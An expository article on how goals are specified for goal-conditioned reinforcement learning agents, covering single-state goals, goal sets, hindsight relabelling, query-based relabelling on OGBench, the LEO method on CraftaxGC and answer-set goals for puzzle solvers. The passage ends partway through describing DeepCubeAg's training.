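# Specifying goals for learning agents when many end states are acceptable or only the goal's properties are known

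## What is a goal-conditioned agent, and what can count as its goal?

A goal-conditioned agent is a computer program, often controlling a robot, that is trained once to reach many different goals and then takes one of them as input each time it runs. For example, a delivery robot might drive to whatever spot the user names, or a mechanical arm might move a block to a chosen position. The field that builds these agents is called goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Users usually specify a goal by giving the agent one complete state of the world to bring about. This works badly when many states would serve equally well, and it fails when the user can list the properties of a good outcome but cannot identify a specific state that has them. The alternative is to give the agent a set of acceptable states, which people have described by selecting the variables that matter, writing logical rules,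 giving examples or using ordinary language.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) define reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent that has to learn how to behave by trial and error in a changing environment. In an invented example, a robot arm works along a row of places numbered 1 to 10, with places 1 to 4 on a table. A cup and the arm's gripper are each at one of these places, and a nearby vase is either whole or broken.

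A *state* gives a value to every variable in this world, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 states. An *action* is a move the agent can make. Here, the gripper moves one place left or right, with or without the cup, and a careless move can knock over the vase. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a number called a *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an attempt (an *episode*). Later rewards usually count for a little less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. With good estimates of value, the agent can choose an action just by comparing the states its actions lead to.

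In the standard problem, a single reward function defines a single task. If the designer rewards the arm for putting the cup at place 3 and later wants the cup at place 7, the values the agent has learned are wrong for the new task, and training starts again.

### The goal as an input

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, took up the case in which the goal keeps changing and proposed an algorithm for it, DG-learning. The method has no reward function. As Kaelbling explains in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, the user names a goal state, and the agent tries to arrive there in as few steps as possible. The agent learns a table of numbers $DG(s,a,g)$. Each is the expected number of steps from state $s$ to goal $g$ if the agent begins with action $a$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. The number is 0 when $s = g$, and otherwise

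$$DG(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} DG(s',a',g),$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The 1 counts the step just taken, and the sum averages the distance still to go over everything that might have happened. To act, the agent looks up its current state and its goal and takes the action with the smallest entry. A different $g$ gives different behaviour from the same table.

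Kaelbling also noticed that a single move gives information about every goal. If the gripper goes from place 5 to place 4, that is true whatever the agent's goal was, so the algorithm can use the move to correct the entries for all goals. Q-learning, the standard method, learns values for one reward function. Kaelbling reports that DG-learning with this "all-goals updating" needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning to cope with changing goals. The drawback is the size of the table. The cup world needs 200 × 200 = 40,000 entries for each action, and a robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for any table.

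In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a single function $V(s,g;\theta)$, typically a neural network with weights $\theta$, that estimates the value of state $s$ for reaching goal $g$. Similar goals share what the network learns, so it can give sensible estimates for goals it never trained on. In one experiment in a small grid maze, Schaul and colleagues trained on half of the goal states and obtained useful policies for the other half. In another, they trained only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and the resulting policy could reach goals in the fourth. Both experiments supplied the correct values as training targets, which is easier than learning them by trial and error, but Schaul and colleagues also trained the function from rewards alone.

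Researchers now write the policy as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, and train it to do well on average over a distribution of goals.

### A goal is a success test

This leaves open what $g$ can be. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines a goal more broadly than as a single state. The *goal space* $\mathcal{G}$ contains every goal the user might ask for. Each goal $g$ has a *success test* $f_g$, a function that takes a state and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent's task is to reach any state $s$ for which $f_g(s) = 1$. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step after which the test fails and 0 for each step after which it passes. The definition also includes a map $m$ from states to goals, which returns for any state $s$ a goal that $s$ already meets, so that $f_{m(s)}(s)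 = 1$.

Liu, Zhu and Zhang's (2022) survey, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, uses nearly the same components. The reward is 1 when the mapped state lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the goal, and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is there because a physical robot will never hit a coordinate exactly.

In one special case of the definition, the goal is a complete state. The goal space is then the state space, the test checks whether $s = g$, and $m$ returns the state unchanged. Andrychowicz and colleagues give another case, in which the state is a point $(x, y)$ in the plane and the goal is a value of $x$ alone. Every point on the vertical line at that $x$ passes the test, and $m$ drops the $y$ coordinate. A goal in this sense is a set of states, its *goal set*, and the success test determines which states belong to it.

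In the cup world the size of the set depends on how much the user says:

- "Cup at place 3, gripper at place 8, vase whole" picks out 1 state.
- "Cup at place 3" picks out 20, one for each combination of gripper position and vase.
- "Cup on the table" picks out 4 × 10 × 2 = 80, and in 40 of them the vase is broken.

The last goal doesn't mention the gripper's position or the vase's condition. Nobody cares where the gripper ends up, so its position is a nuisance variable. The user probably does care about the vase, but an agent that smashes it on the way to the table still meets the goal. The broken vase is a simple example of a side effect.

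"Cup at place 3" is a *partial assignment*. It gives a value to one variable, leaves the rest blank, and stands for every state in which the cup is there. This world has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 partial assignments, since each variable either takes one of its values or stays blank, and 200 of them are complete states. But there are $2^{200}$ possible goal sets. "Cup on the table" is one of the many that no partial assignment over the three original variables can express, because it allows four values of the cup's position and forbids six. It can be written as a partial assignment only if someone adds a variable that records whether the cup is on the table. The designer's description of the world therefore limits which goals are easy to state.

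Other researchers have defined goals just as broadly. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes a goal as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states. The constraints can be so strict that only one point satisfies them, or as loose as an instruction to find a red object or a wooden one. The survey then splits the goal into a compact code that the policy takes as input and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. This split is useful because the two parts can take different forms. For example, the code might be a sentence while the function checks the positions of objects. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023), which is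 about choosing goals to practise on, defines each goal as a set of states and gives the agent a reward of 1 when it enters that set.

Researchers have often worked with a narrower range of goals than their definitions allow. Schaul and colleagues listed sets of states and continuous regions among possible goals but, except where they noted otherwise, worked with "the simple case where goals are states themselves". Eleven years later, *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) still assumes for its theorems that the goal space equals the state space. Liu and colleagues note that when goals are given as images, the state and the goal are both pictures and the map between them is the identity. A photograph used to specify that the cup should be on the table therefore also specifies a particular position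 for the gripper.

Defining a goal as a single complete state is convenient because every state the agent visits can serve as a practice goal, and nobody has to write a test for success. The method does not require this convention, however. In the robot experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a goal specified three coordinates for an object, with a tolerance, and left the posture of the arm free.

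### Learning from a failed attempt

The drawback of rewarding only success is that an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion states, and beyond that size, they argue, a standard algorithm will never see any reward other than −1. Better exploration does not help much, because there are too many states to visit.

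Their remedy is *hindsight relabelling*, training on a past attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal. Suppose the user asks for the cup at place 3. The cup and gripper start together at place 9, and the untrained arm carries the cup to 8, back to 9, to 8 again and then to 7, where time runs out. The test for "cup at place 3" failed after each of the four moves, so the rewards were −1, −1, −1, −1, and the agent can't tell from them which moves were good. The algorithm stores this record, then applies $m$ to the final state to get the goal "cup at place 7" and stores the same four moves again under that goal. The recomputed rewards are −1, −1, −1, 0. The 0 marks a success, so the agent can learn from the second record which moves bring the cup to place 7. Because the same network is used for all goals, some of what it learns also applies to place 3.

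Hindsight relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do, so the record of moves stays true under any goal. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, able to learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. Kaelbling's all-goals updating relied on the same fact, but it corrected the table for every goal after each move. Hindsight relabelling picks only a few goals that the attempt reached, which makes it practical when there are too many goals to list.

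On the bit-flipping problem, the same learning algorithm managed strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to hit a puck so that it slid to a spot out of reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The basic algorithm solved none of these tasks, but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. The simplest version relabels each move with only the last state of the attempt, but the best results came from using four or eight states that the arm reached later in the same attempt. When they transferred the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded in 2 out of 5 trials, and in 5 out of 5 after they retrained it with noise in the observed positions. Five trials is very few, so the simulated results are stronger evidence.

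They also tried a reward that grows as the object gets closer to the target. With that reward the arm failed all three tasks, with or without relabelling. One explanation they offer is that a policy can do well at getting the object close to the target but still do poorly at the task itself. The distance reward also penalises every push in the wrong direction, and some of their agents learned not to touch the box at all. This result is encouraging for goals with many acceptable states, because a yes-or-no test is often the only measure anyone can write down for them.

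To use relabelling, the designer needs little beyond the map $m$, which finds a goal that a given state meets. The map doesn't have to find a state that meets a given goal. When goals are sets, one state meets many goals, so the choice among them begins to matter.

### What a set of states is worth

If a goal can be a set, the agent needs to know how good its present position is for reaching the set. When actions have certain outcomes the answer is simple. Write $d(s,g)$ for the smallest number of moves from state $s$ to state $g$. The distance to a goal set $X$ is then the distance to its nearest member:

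$$d(s,X) = \min_{g \in X} d(s,g).$$

The shortest route into the set is the route to its nearest member, because every route into the set ends at some member. With cup and gripper at place 9, place 3 is six moves away and place 4 is five, so "cup on the table" is five moves away. An agent trained only on complete states can therefore handle this goal without further training by evaluating the 80 members and heading for the closest.

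The rule fails when actions have random outcomes, and how it fails depends on what "reaching" a goal means. Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish three senses in the literature. The agent may collect reward every time it visits the goal, only if it is there at one exact moment, or if it arrives at any time before a deadline. They prove that the three senses can require different policies in the same environment. In their example, an agent must cross a river and can either jump, which works 8% of the time from one starting point, or take a slower bridge. The better choice depends on the deadline and on how heavily delay counts.

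Here, a goal's value is the probability of reaching it before a deadline. States $A$ and $B$ differ only in whether the cup stands at place 3 or place 4. One action leads to $A$ or $B$ with probability 0.5 each, and there is no time for a second try. The action reaches the set $\{A, B\}$ with probability 1 but each state alone with probability 0.5, so the set has a higher value than its best member.

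An agent that ignores this can also choose the wrong action. Suppose the arm has a second option, a careful placement that puts the cup at place 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise drops it on the floor. An agent that picks the most reachable member of the set and then pursues it will choose $A$ and the careful placement, and will fail three times in ten. An agent that evaluates the whole set will choose the first option, which never fails.

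The same holds if one counts steps, as Kaelbling did. To extend her formula to sets, one only has to make the distance 0 whenever $s$ belongs to $X$, instead of only when $s$ equals $g$. Suppose the agent can repeat the even-odds action as often as it likes, including from $B$. It reaches $\{A, B\}$ in one step, but needs two steps on average to reach $A$ because half of its attempts land on $B$.

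Under the deadline measure, the value of a set is at least the value of its best member, because reaching that member also reaches the set, and at most the sum of its members' values. With the even-odds action, the set's value equals that sum. With a precise arm that puts the cup where it aims, it equals the best member's value, so the nearest-member rule does no harm. A puck that slides to an uncertain stop falls somewhere between the two. Single-state values are therefore enough to plan for a set when the world is predictable, but otherwise the agent has to learn the value of the set itself.

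### Many acceptable states, or none known

Goals of this kind raise two difficulties that are easy to confuse. The first is that many states are acceptable. A user who wants the cup on the table can easily name a good state, since any of the 40 with an intact vase will do. But naming one adds requirements the user does not have, such as a position for the gripper, and the agent will spend effort meeting them or fail for missing them.

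The other difficulty is that the user may not know any acceptable state in advance. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a lock wants it open, and exactly one setting of the dials will open it. They can easily test a setting by pulling the shackle, but they cannot tell the agent which setting to reach. An agent that accepts only complete states as goals is useless to this person, because they would need to know the combination to specify the goal.

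A school timetable has both difficulties. The head teacher can say that no teacher may be in two rooms at once and that no class may have more than six lessons a day, and can check any finished timetable against those rules. Thousands of timetables might pass, but the head teacher cannot produce even one before the work begins. Someone could specify the goal for the cup completely by listing all 40 acceptable states, which would take a few minutes. Nobody has such a list for the timetable, so the agent has to be given the goal as a test.

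## What goes wrong when the goal must be one complete state?

Researchers still train many goal-conditioned agents with complete states as goals. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) explain why they kept this convention in *OGBench*, a benchmark that several later studies use. OGBench tests *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded attempts and can't experiment. It has 85 such datasets from eight types of simulated environment. In some, the agent steers a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid through a maze. In others, a robot arm stacks cubes, opens a locked drawer or presses buttons to solve a puzzle.

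Park and colleagues used the whole state space as the goal space and deliberately excluded goals that specify only part of the state, such as the agent's position. This lets the same training procedure work in every environment, because nobody has to specify which variables matter.

OGBench's tests are less strict than its goals. Each task has five test goals and its own rule for success. When the task is to move one cube, the agent receives a complete state of 28 numbers as its goal, but it succeeds if the cube comes within 4 centimetres of its target, so only the three numbers that give the cube's position count. This mismatch makes OGBench good for measuring the harm that complete-state goals do. Park and colleagues also supply a variant of each task in which the goal contains only the relevant variables.

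### Matching variables that do not matter

In the one-cube task, 19 of the 28 numbers describe the robot: the angles and speeds of its six joints, the position and direction of its hand, and the state of its gripper. The other nine describe the cube, and six of those give its orientation. To reach a recorded state exactly, the arm would have to put the cube in the right place at the right angle, then return to its recorded posture with every joint moving at its recorded speed.

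Hindsight relabelling does not remove the problem, because each goal it assigns is still one exact state. An attempt that leaves the cube where the goal specifies but the arm slightly higher counts as a failure.

In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) trained one agent to predict how many steps remained before it reached its goal, then plotted the prediction over an attempt in which the arm put the cube in its target position. With complete-state goals, the prediction stayed near its maximum even as the cube arrived, whereas with goals that specified only the cube's position, it fell as the cube approached. This is a single attempt, but it illustrates the difficulty well. An agent that chooses actions by comparing predicted distances to the goal gets little guidance when those predictions hardly change.

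Requiring one complete goal state can hurt learning even when the user cares about every part of that state. In *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) trained a simulated arm to rearrange pucks on a table. A standard algorithm with hindsight relabelling, which received the coordinates of all the pucks as one list, could rearrange two pucks but failed to rearrange any when there were three or four. Their own agent, which practised moving one puck at a time and moved them in turn when tested, could still rearrange three and four. The two agents also had different network designs, so the goals may not explain the whole difference.

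### Naming a state that is out of reach

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel to a lobby, and the user gives it as a goal a state recorded last week, with the parcel in the lobby, the robot beside it and the battery at 90%. Today the robot starts with its battery at 60%, and the building has no charger. It could deliver the parcel in 40 moves, but it cannot reach the recorded state. If every step without success earns −1, as in hindsight relabelling, then every action has the same value and the robot has no reason to drive to the lobby.

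In the notation of the previous section, $d(s,g) \ge d(s,X)$ whenever $g$ belongs to the goal set $X$. The difference is the extra distance that comes from naming one state instead of the set. It is zero if the user names the nearest acceptable state, and infinite in the battery example. Usually it is somewhere in between, and the agent wastes time on details or runs out of time. The user can't easily avoid this by choosing the state more carefully, because finding the nearest acceptable state requires already knowing how the robot will do the job.

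### Pictures as goals

A photograph is an easy way to specify a goal, but it records many details that the user did not mean to ask for. Zadaianchuk and colleagues explain that the difference between the photograph and the camera's current image, the obvious measure of success, has little to do with how far apart the two situations are. Moving a small puck across the table changes only a few pixels, whereas a shift in the lighting can change all of them.

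Researchers have therefore tried to convert each goal into a code that omits the irrelevant detail. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe a goal by its distances from all other states. In a world with $K$ states the code is

$$\varphi(g) = \left[d^*(s_1,g),\, d^*(s_2,g),\, \ldots,\, d^*(s_K,g)\right],$$

where $d^*(s,g)$ measures how long the best policy takes to get from $s$ to $g$. They prove that the code contains enough information to act optimally. They also prove that two pictures of the same underlying situation have the same code, so changes in lighting or background drop out. Larger worlds have too many states for such a list, so in practice a network learns a short approximation. It improved performance across 20 OGBench tasks, some with pictures and some without.

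However, the proof covers only noise in the picture. For a robot arm, the underlying situation includes the arm's pose as well as the objects' positions, so two photographs of the same cube with the arm in different poses are still different goals, and the agent has to match the pose. An agent can learn from data about how the world behaves which details are noise, but not which of the remaining details the user cares about.

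Removing too much detail can also hurt performance. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) reports that an agent performed worse with codes trained to predict the value of a state, because they compressed the noise but also discarded features the agent needed to choose its actions.

### One achieved state, many goal sets

Vélez García and colleagues propose a remedy, *Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling*, that keeps the convenience of learning from recorded states. An attempt that reaches a state also reaches every set of states that contains it. Suppose an arm leaves a cube at the back of the table and finishes with its gripper open. Standard relabelling with complete states uses the recording only as an example of reaching that exact state. Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling can also use it as an example of moving the cube to that spot, of opening the gripper, and of doing both.

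In the original experiments on hindsight relabelling, goals already left out some variables, but the designers chose which ones before training. An agent trained this way to reach positions can't later accept a goal about orientation. Vélez García and colleagues made the choice of variables part of the input.

A goal in their method consists of a *reference state* $g$, which supplies values, and a *query* $q$, which marks the variables that count. The query is a list of zeros and ones with one entry for each of the $D$ numbers in the state, and at least one entry must be 1. Together they form a partial assignment, whose goal set is

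$$\mathcal{G}(g,q) = \{\,s' : s'_i = g_i \text{ for every } i \text{ with } q_i = 1\,\}.$$

In place of exact equality, the method measures the average squared error over the variables that count:

$$d_q(s',g) = \frac{1}{\lVert q\rVert_0}\sum_{i=1}^{D} q_i\,(s'_i-g_i)^2.$$

Here $\lVert q\rVert_0$ is the number of ones in the query. If two variables count and are off by 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. The success test passes if $d_q(s',g) \le \epsilon_q$, where $\epsilon_q$ is a tolerance. If the query is all ones, the method is the same as ordinary relabelling with complete states.

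Averaging over more variables makes an error in any one of them count less. An error of 0.6 in one variable gives a distance of 0.36 if only that variable counts, but about 0.013 if all 28 count and the rest match perfectly. With the same tolerance for both queries, a cube that is clearly in the wrong place could pass the longer one. The tolerance can differ between queries, so it could be adjusted to correct for this. When Vélez García and colleagues later tested several kinds of goal, they set a separate limit for each group of variables and required the state to meet every limit.

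Training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a recorded attempt and one move from it, consisting of a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. Choose a reference state. When the agent is learning values, this is a later state from the same attempt half the time, a random state from the dataset 30% of the time, and the current state otherwise. When it is learning its policy, the reference is always a later state from the same attempt.
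3. Draw a query. With probability 0.15 it marks every variable, and with probability 0.15 it marks a random scatter of them. Otherwise it marks between one and four blocks of neighbouring variables.
4. Build the goal input from the current state, the reference state and the query, with learned filler values in place of the variables that do not count. The agent also sees its full current state separately, because it still has to control the whole arm.
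5. Apply the success test for this reference state and query, and set the reward accordingly.
6. Update the agent with its usual learning rule.

The queries in step 3 need no labels, but they depend on the order of the variables in the state. A cube's three coordinates are listed together, so a random block of consecutive variables often covers something meaningful. A second version takes its queries from named groups of variables, such as the cube's position or the robot's pose. When the agent runs, the user supplies a reference state and a query, and can change either without retraining the agent.

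### How much the queries helped

Vélez García and colleagues tested the method on eight OGBench tasks with five learning algorithms, one of which imitates recorded moves while the others estimate values or distances. For each combination of task and algorithm, they trained five agents with different random seeds. They compared queries with complete-state goals and with a *hand-chosen projection*, in which the designer decides before training to keep only the variables that the official test uses.

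On the five robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 24.5% with complete-state goals, 55.0% with queries and 60.6% with the hand-chosen projection. Queries gave most of the projection's improvement over complete-state goals without anyone choosing the variables in advance. On the two PointMaze tasks, where the agent steers a point, the corresponding averages were nearly equal, at 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%, because the state of a point contains hardly any nuisance variables.

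The results for AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through the maze, were worse. One algorithm's success rate fell from 82% with complete-state goals to 54% with queries, and another's from 61% to 30%. A third barely changed (95% to 93%), and two improved, from 21% to 28% and from 18% to 44%. Averaged over all five, success fell from 55% to 50%, while the hand-chosen projection achieved 80%. The ant's joints are nuisance variables in a navigation task, so ignoring them should have helped, but practising on random queries did not reliably teach the agents to do so. Drawing queries from named groups raised the two algorithms that lost most to 68% and 34%, still below their complete-state results. Vélez García and colleagues warn that practising on many kinds of query at once may cause interference, and that the results depend on the choice of queries, the size of the network and the coverage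 of the data.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. To fit their computing budget, they trained each agent with a fifth as many updates as OGBench prescribes, though each update used eight times as much data. Some of their complete-state agents did much worse than those in the published OGBench results. In AntMaze, for example, contrastive reinforcement learning scored 21%, while Park and colleagues reported 95%.

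Four of the five algorithms appear in both studies. With complete-state goals, these four average 30% on the arm tasks in the published results and 25% in the rerun. With queries they average 51%, so most of the advantage of queries remains when the published results are used, though this comparison is rough. The exception is GCIQL, a value-learning method whose published average of 56% is slightly above the 55% it reached with queries.

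Other evidence suggests that goals matter less in mazes. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) encoded goals in OGBench mazes using exact distances, then deliberately degraded the encoding. Success hardly changed, but it more than doubled when they made the same changes to the agent's representation of its current state. Complete-state goals therefore seem to do the most harm when a robot handles objects, and much less when it only has to reach a location.

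### One agent, several kinds of goal

A hand-chosen projection does slightly better than queries on average, but it can specify only one kind of goal. Vélez García and colleagues trained agents with queries on the one-cube task, then gave them seven kinds of goal, changing only the query and the reference state. They gave the same goals to agents trained on complete states.

| What the goal specifies | Success with complete states | Success with queries |
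|---|---|---|
| Cube position (official test) | 93% | 100% |
| Cube angle | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and angle | 52% | 29% |
| Position of a cube held in the air | 65% | 99% |
| Hand position | 78% | 98% |
| Hand position and angle | 72% | 99% |
| Hand position, angle and gripper opening | 59% | 85% |

The rows about the hand show how an unwanted requirement lowers the success rate. A user who wants the hand at a certain point doesn't care about the cube, but the complete reference state also specifies the cube's position. An agent that tries to match the whole state has to move the cube as well, and it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 98% for the agent with a query.

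Queries did not help with the cube's angle, and they made it much harder to get its position and angle right together. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the data may contain too few useful examples of such combinations, or that the different queries interfere with each other in training. The scoring was also lenient for both kinds of agent, because an attempt counted as a success if the state passed the test at any moment. A hand that swung through its target without stopping would have passed.

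All these experiments were run in simulation, with states made up of separate, meaningful numbers. A camera image has no single entry for the position of a cube, so a query over its pixels would be useless. Vélez García and colleagues say that real robots would need other variables to choose from, such as detected objects or key points.

### Worlds that never repeat

A complete state can serve as a goal only if the agent can return to it. In a game that generates a new map for every attempt, the agent can't return to a state from an earlier attempt, because the old map is part of that state. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, built a benchmark from one such game, Craftax. The player sees only part of the map while gathering materials, making tools, fighting creatures and descending through a dungeon. The agent never sees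 the same observation twice, so a target state would be meaningless.

Matthews and colleagues therefore wrote 512 conditions to use as goals and called the result CraftaxGC. A goal may be to hold a certain number of pieces of wood, stand next to a tree, own a stone pickaxe or reach a given level of the dungeon. A program can check each goal from the agent's current observation. They also made an easier version with 136 goals, based on Craftax-Classic, a simpler form of the game.

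When goals are properties of states, one state can meet many goals. An agent that holds five pieces of wood, owns a stone pickaxe and has a furnace to its right has met three. Contrastive reinforcement learning can't handle this without changes, because it assumes that each state corresponds to exactly one goal. The usual form of hindsight relabelling makes the same assumption. It can be adapted to relabel with any of the goals a state meets, but then someone has to decide which to use.

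Matthews and colleagues avoid the decision by learning about every goal from every move, as Kaelbling did with her table in 1993. The simple way to do this with a neural network is to copy each move 512 times, once for each goal, which is far too slow. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes a state and a goal and returns a value for each action. Their method, *Learning Everything all at Once* (LEO), instead uses a network that takes only the state and returns a grid of values, with a row for each goal and a column for each action.

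After a move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, training reduces the following error for every goal $g$ at the same time:

$$\left(R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s',a') - Q_g(s,a)\right)^2.$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the entry in the grid for goal $g$ and action $a$, $R_g(s')$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$ under goal $g$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose the move gives the agent its first piece of wood. The row for "one piece of wood" receives a reward of 1, the row for "own a stone pickaxe" receives 0, and a single pass through the network corrects all 512 rows. The update doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing, so the agent learns from attempts that failed. To pursue a goal, the agent looks up that goal's row and takes the action with the highest value.

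This made training 34% slower than learning about one goal per move. Copying every move for all 512 goals would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

### Strong on hard goals, weak on easy ones

On the full game, LEO's average success rate was clearly higher than that of standard methods, including one with hindsight relabelling. On Craftax-Classic, LEO did worse than hindsight relabelling. Matthews and colleagues then varied the number of goals in the full game. As they added goals, the performance of PPO, a standard method, fell steadily because it learned about only one goal from each move. LEO's performance stopped falling at around 150 goals.

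LEO also did worse than the standard methods on many easy goals. Matthews and colleagues think this is because its network isn't given the agent's current goal. It has to compute values for all 512 goals, though the agent uses only one of those values, so little of the network's capacity is available for each goal. An ordinary goal-conditioned network takes the goal as an input and can use all its computation for that goal.

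They therefore trained a network of each kind on the same experience and combined them, which they call Dual LEO. In one version, the agent adds the two networks' values, with a weight of 0.3 on LEO's and 0.7 on the other's. For example, the ordinary network never learned on its own to reach the goal of holding one piece of coal. LEO's network learned to reach it early but not very well, which produced some successful attempts. The ordinary network learned from these and eventually became much better than LEO's. Dual LEO did well on hard goals and still did well on easy ones. Another version of it, which trains PPO to imitate LEO's choices, had the best average on both forms of the game.

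Much of CraftaxGC remains unsolved. After a billion steps in the full game, the version that adds values together reached the goal "own a stone pickaxe" in 87% of attempts and "one piece of coal" in 57%. It reached the first level of the dungeon in 20%, almost never reached the second, and never made an iron pickaxe. For many of the 512 goals, every method's success rate stayed at zero.

The results for arrows show that a goal can also be too exact, ruling out outcomes that would serve the user just as well. The agent succeeded 81% of the time when the goal was two arrows and 69% when it was four, but only 1% when it was one or three. The likely reason is that arrows come in pairs and each goal demands an exact number. If a user needed an arrow and asked for one, the agent would almost always fail, even though it could usually get two. A goal described by a condition instead of a complete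 state has the same problem if the condition is narrower than what the user wants.

### A list of conditions or a choice of variables

The two methods are flexible in different ways. A query over 28 variables can mark them in $2^{28}-1$ ways, or about 268 million, and the user can give the marked variables any values without writing a success test for each combination. A query can also join requirements, such as a position for the cube and an opening for the gripper. LEO can pursue only the goals on its list. Even if the list contains "own a stone pickaxe" and "stand next to a furnace", it has no row for doing both at once, and the values in the two separate rows don't determine the value of the combination. The designer would have to add a new row and train it. LEO also treats every goal separately, so it can't use the similarity between holding six pieces of wood and holding seven. For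 goals that vary continuously, such as points in a maze, Matthews and colleagues replaced each goal with the nearest point on a grid, but they note that this would not work with many dimensions.

On the other hand, an entry on LEO's list can be any condition a program can check. One CraftaxGC goal is to hold between 10 and 14 pieces of wood, and another is to stand with a tree on the left, wherever that tree is. A query over the agent's coordinates and the contents of the map can't express either goal, because a query, like any partial assignment, can only fix a variable at one value or ignore it.

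The methods also differ in what the user has to know. A query still needs a reference state to supply the values, even if only a few of them count. For the lock with the forgotten combination, the user can mark "open" as the only variable that matters, provided the state has such a variable. But a timetable's state may have no variable that means "no clashes", and the user has no clash-free timetable to copy values from. A condition from a list needs only a test, not a reference state, but someone must write the test before training begins. Training on random subsets of logical facts, instead of random subsets of numbers, is one way to let users state such conditions after training.

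## How can rules describe a goal when nobody knows a state that meets them?

In classical planning, the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions from a formal problem description, people have long stated goals as partial descriptions. Sardiña's *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning* gives the example of a character who can patrol when no monster is in sight and fight a monster when there is one. The goal is a partial assignment because it specifies only one fact, "area patrolled".

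Planners can accept such goals because they use the facts in the goal to estimate the remaining distance to it. The crudest estimate counts how many of those facts are still false. In the world of the cup and the robot arm, the goal "cup at place 3 and gripper at place 8" gets an estimate of 2 if neither fact holds, however far the arm has to travel. Fast Downward, a planner that researchers often use for comparison, offers this estimate and several more careful ones. One of these is the length of a solution to an easier version of the problem, in which facts never become false once they are true. These estimates need no training and work for any set of facts, but they can guide the search poorly in hard puzzles such as the Rubik's cube.

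### A distance estimate for one goal

DeepCubeA, a program from 2019, uses a neural network to estimate the distance instead. Agostinelli, in *Deep Learning, Reinforcement Learning, and Heuristic Search*, explains how it works. The program makes training examples by starting from the solved puzzle and taking moves in reverse. It then trains a function $h(s)$, the estimated cost of getting from state $s$ to the solution, by repeatedly applying the update

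$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_{a}\left[c(s,a) + h(s_a)\right],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and $s_a$ is the state it leads to. If every move costs 1, the estimate for a state becomes one more than the lowest estimate among its neighbours. The estimate for the solved state is always 0, and correct values spread outwards from there. This is Kaelbling's formula for the number of steps to a goal, without the random outcomes and with only one goal.

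Always moving to the neighbour with the lowest estimate did not solve every puzzle, so DeepCubeA combines the network with *A\* search*. The search keeps a list of partial routes and extends those with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. With A\* search, DeepCubeA solved every test puzzle of seven kinds, including the Rubik's cube and a sliding puzzle with 48 tiles.

Training builds the goal into this network's weights, so a user who wants a different pattern on the cube has to train another network, which takes more than a day. The alternative is to train a network that takes a complete state as an input goal, using many such goals, then estimate the distance to each member of the goal set and take the minimum. This is impractical for large sets. Suppose the user wants a white cross, meaning that the four edge pieces next to the white centre all show white on that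 face. About $5.5 \times 10^{15}$ cube states, or one in 7,920, have this property. A computer that evaluated a million of them per second would need more than 170 years. Evaluating a sample would be faster, but the sample might omit all the nearby members, and a user who knows only the properties of a good state has no members to sample.

### Deleting facts at random

Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024), in *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, restored partial goals to learned distance estimates. Their program, DeepCubeAg, describes a state $s$ by the set $F(s)$ of all facts that hold in it. For the Rubik's cube, a fact gives the colour of the sticker at one position, such as "the sticker at position 12 is red", and a state consists of 54 such facts. A goal is any set of facts $A$, and its goal set is

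$$X_A = \{\,s : A \subseteq F(s)\,\}.$$

Four facts are enough to specify a white cross. Adding a fact to $A$ can only shrink the goal set, and if $A$ is empty, every state meets the goal.

The network now takes the goal as a second input and returns $h(s,A)$, an estimate of the distance from $s$ to the nearest state in $X_A$. The distance to the nearest member is the right quantity because moves in these puzzles have certain outcomes. For the cube, training goes as follows:

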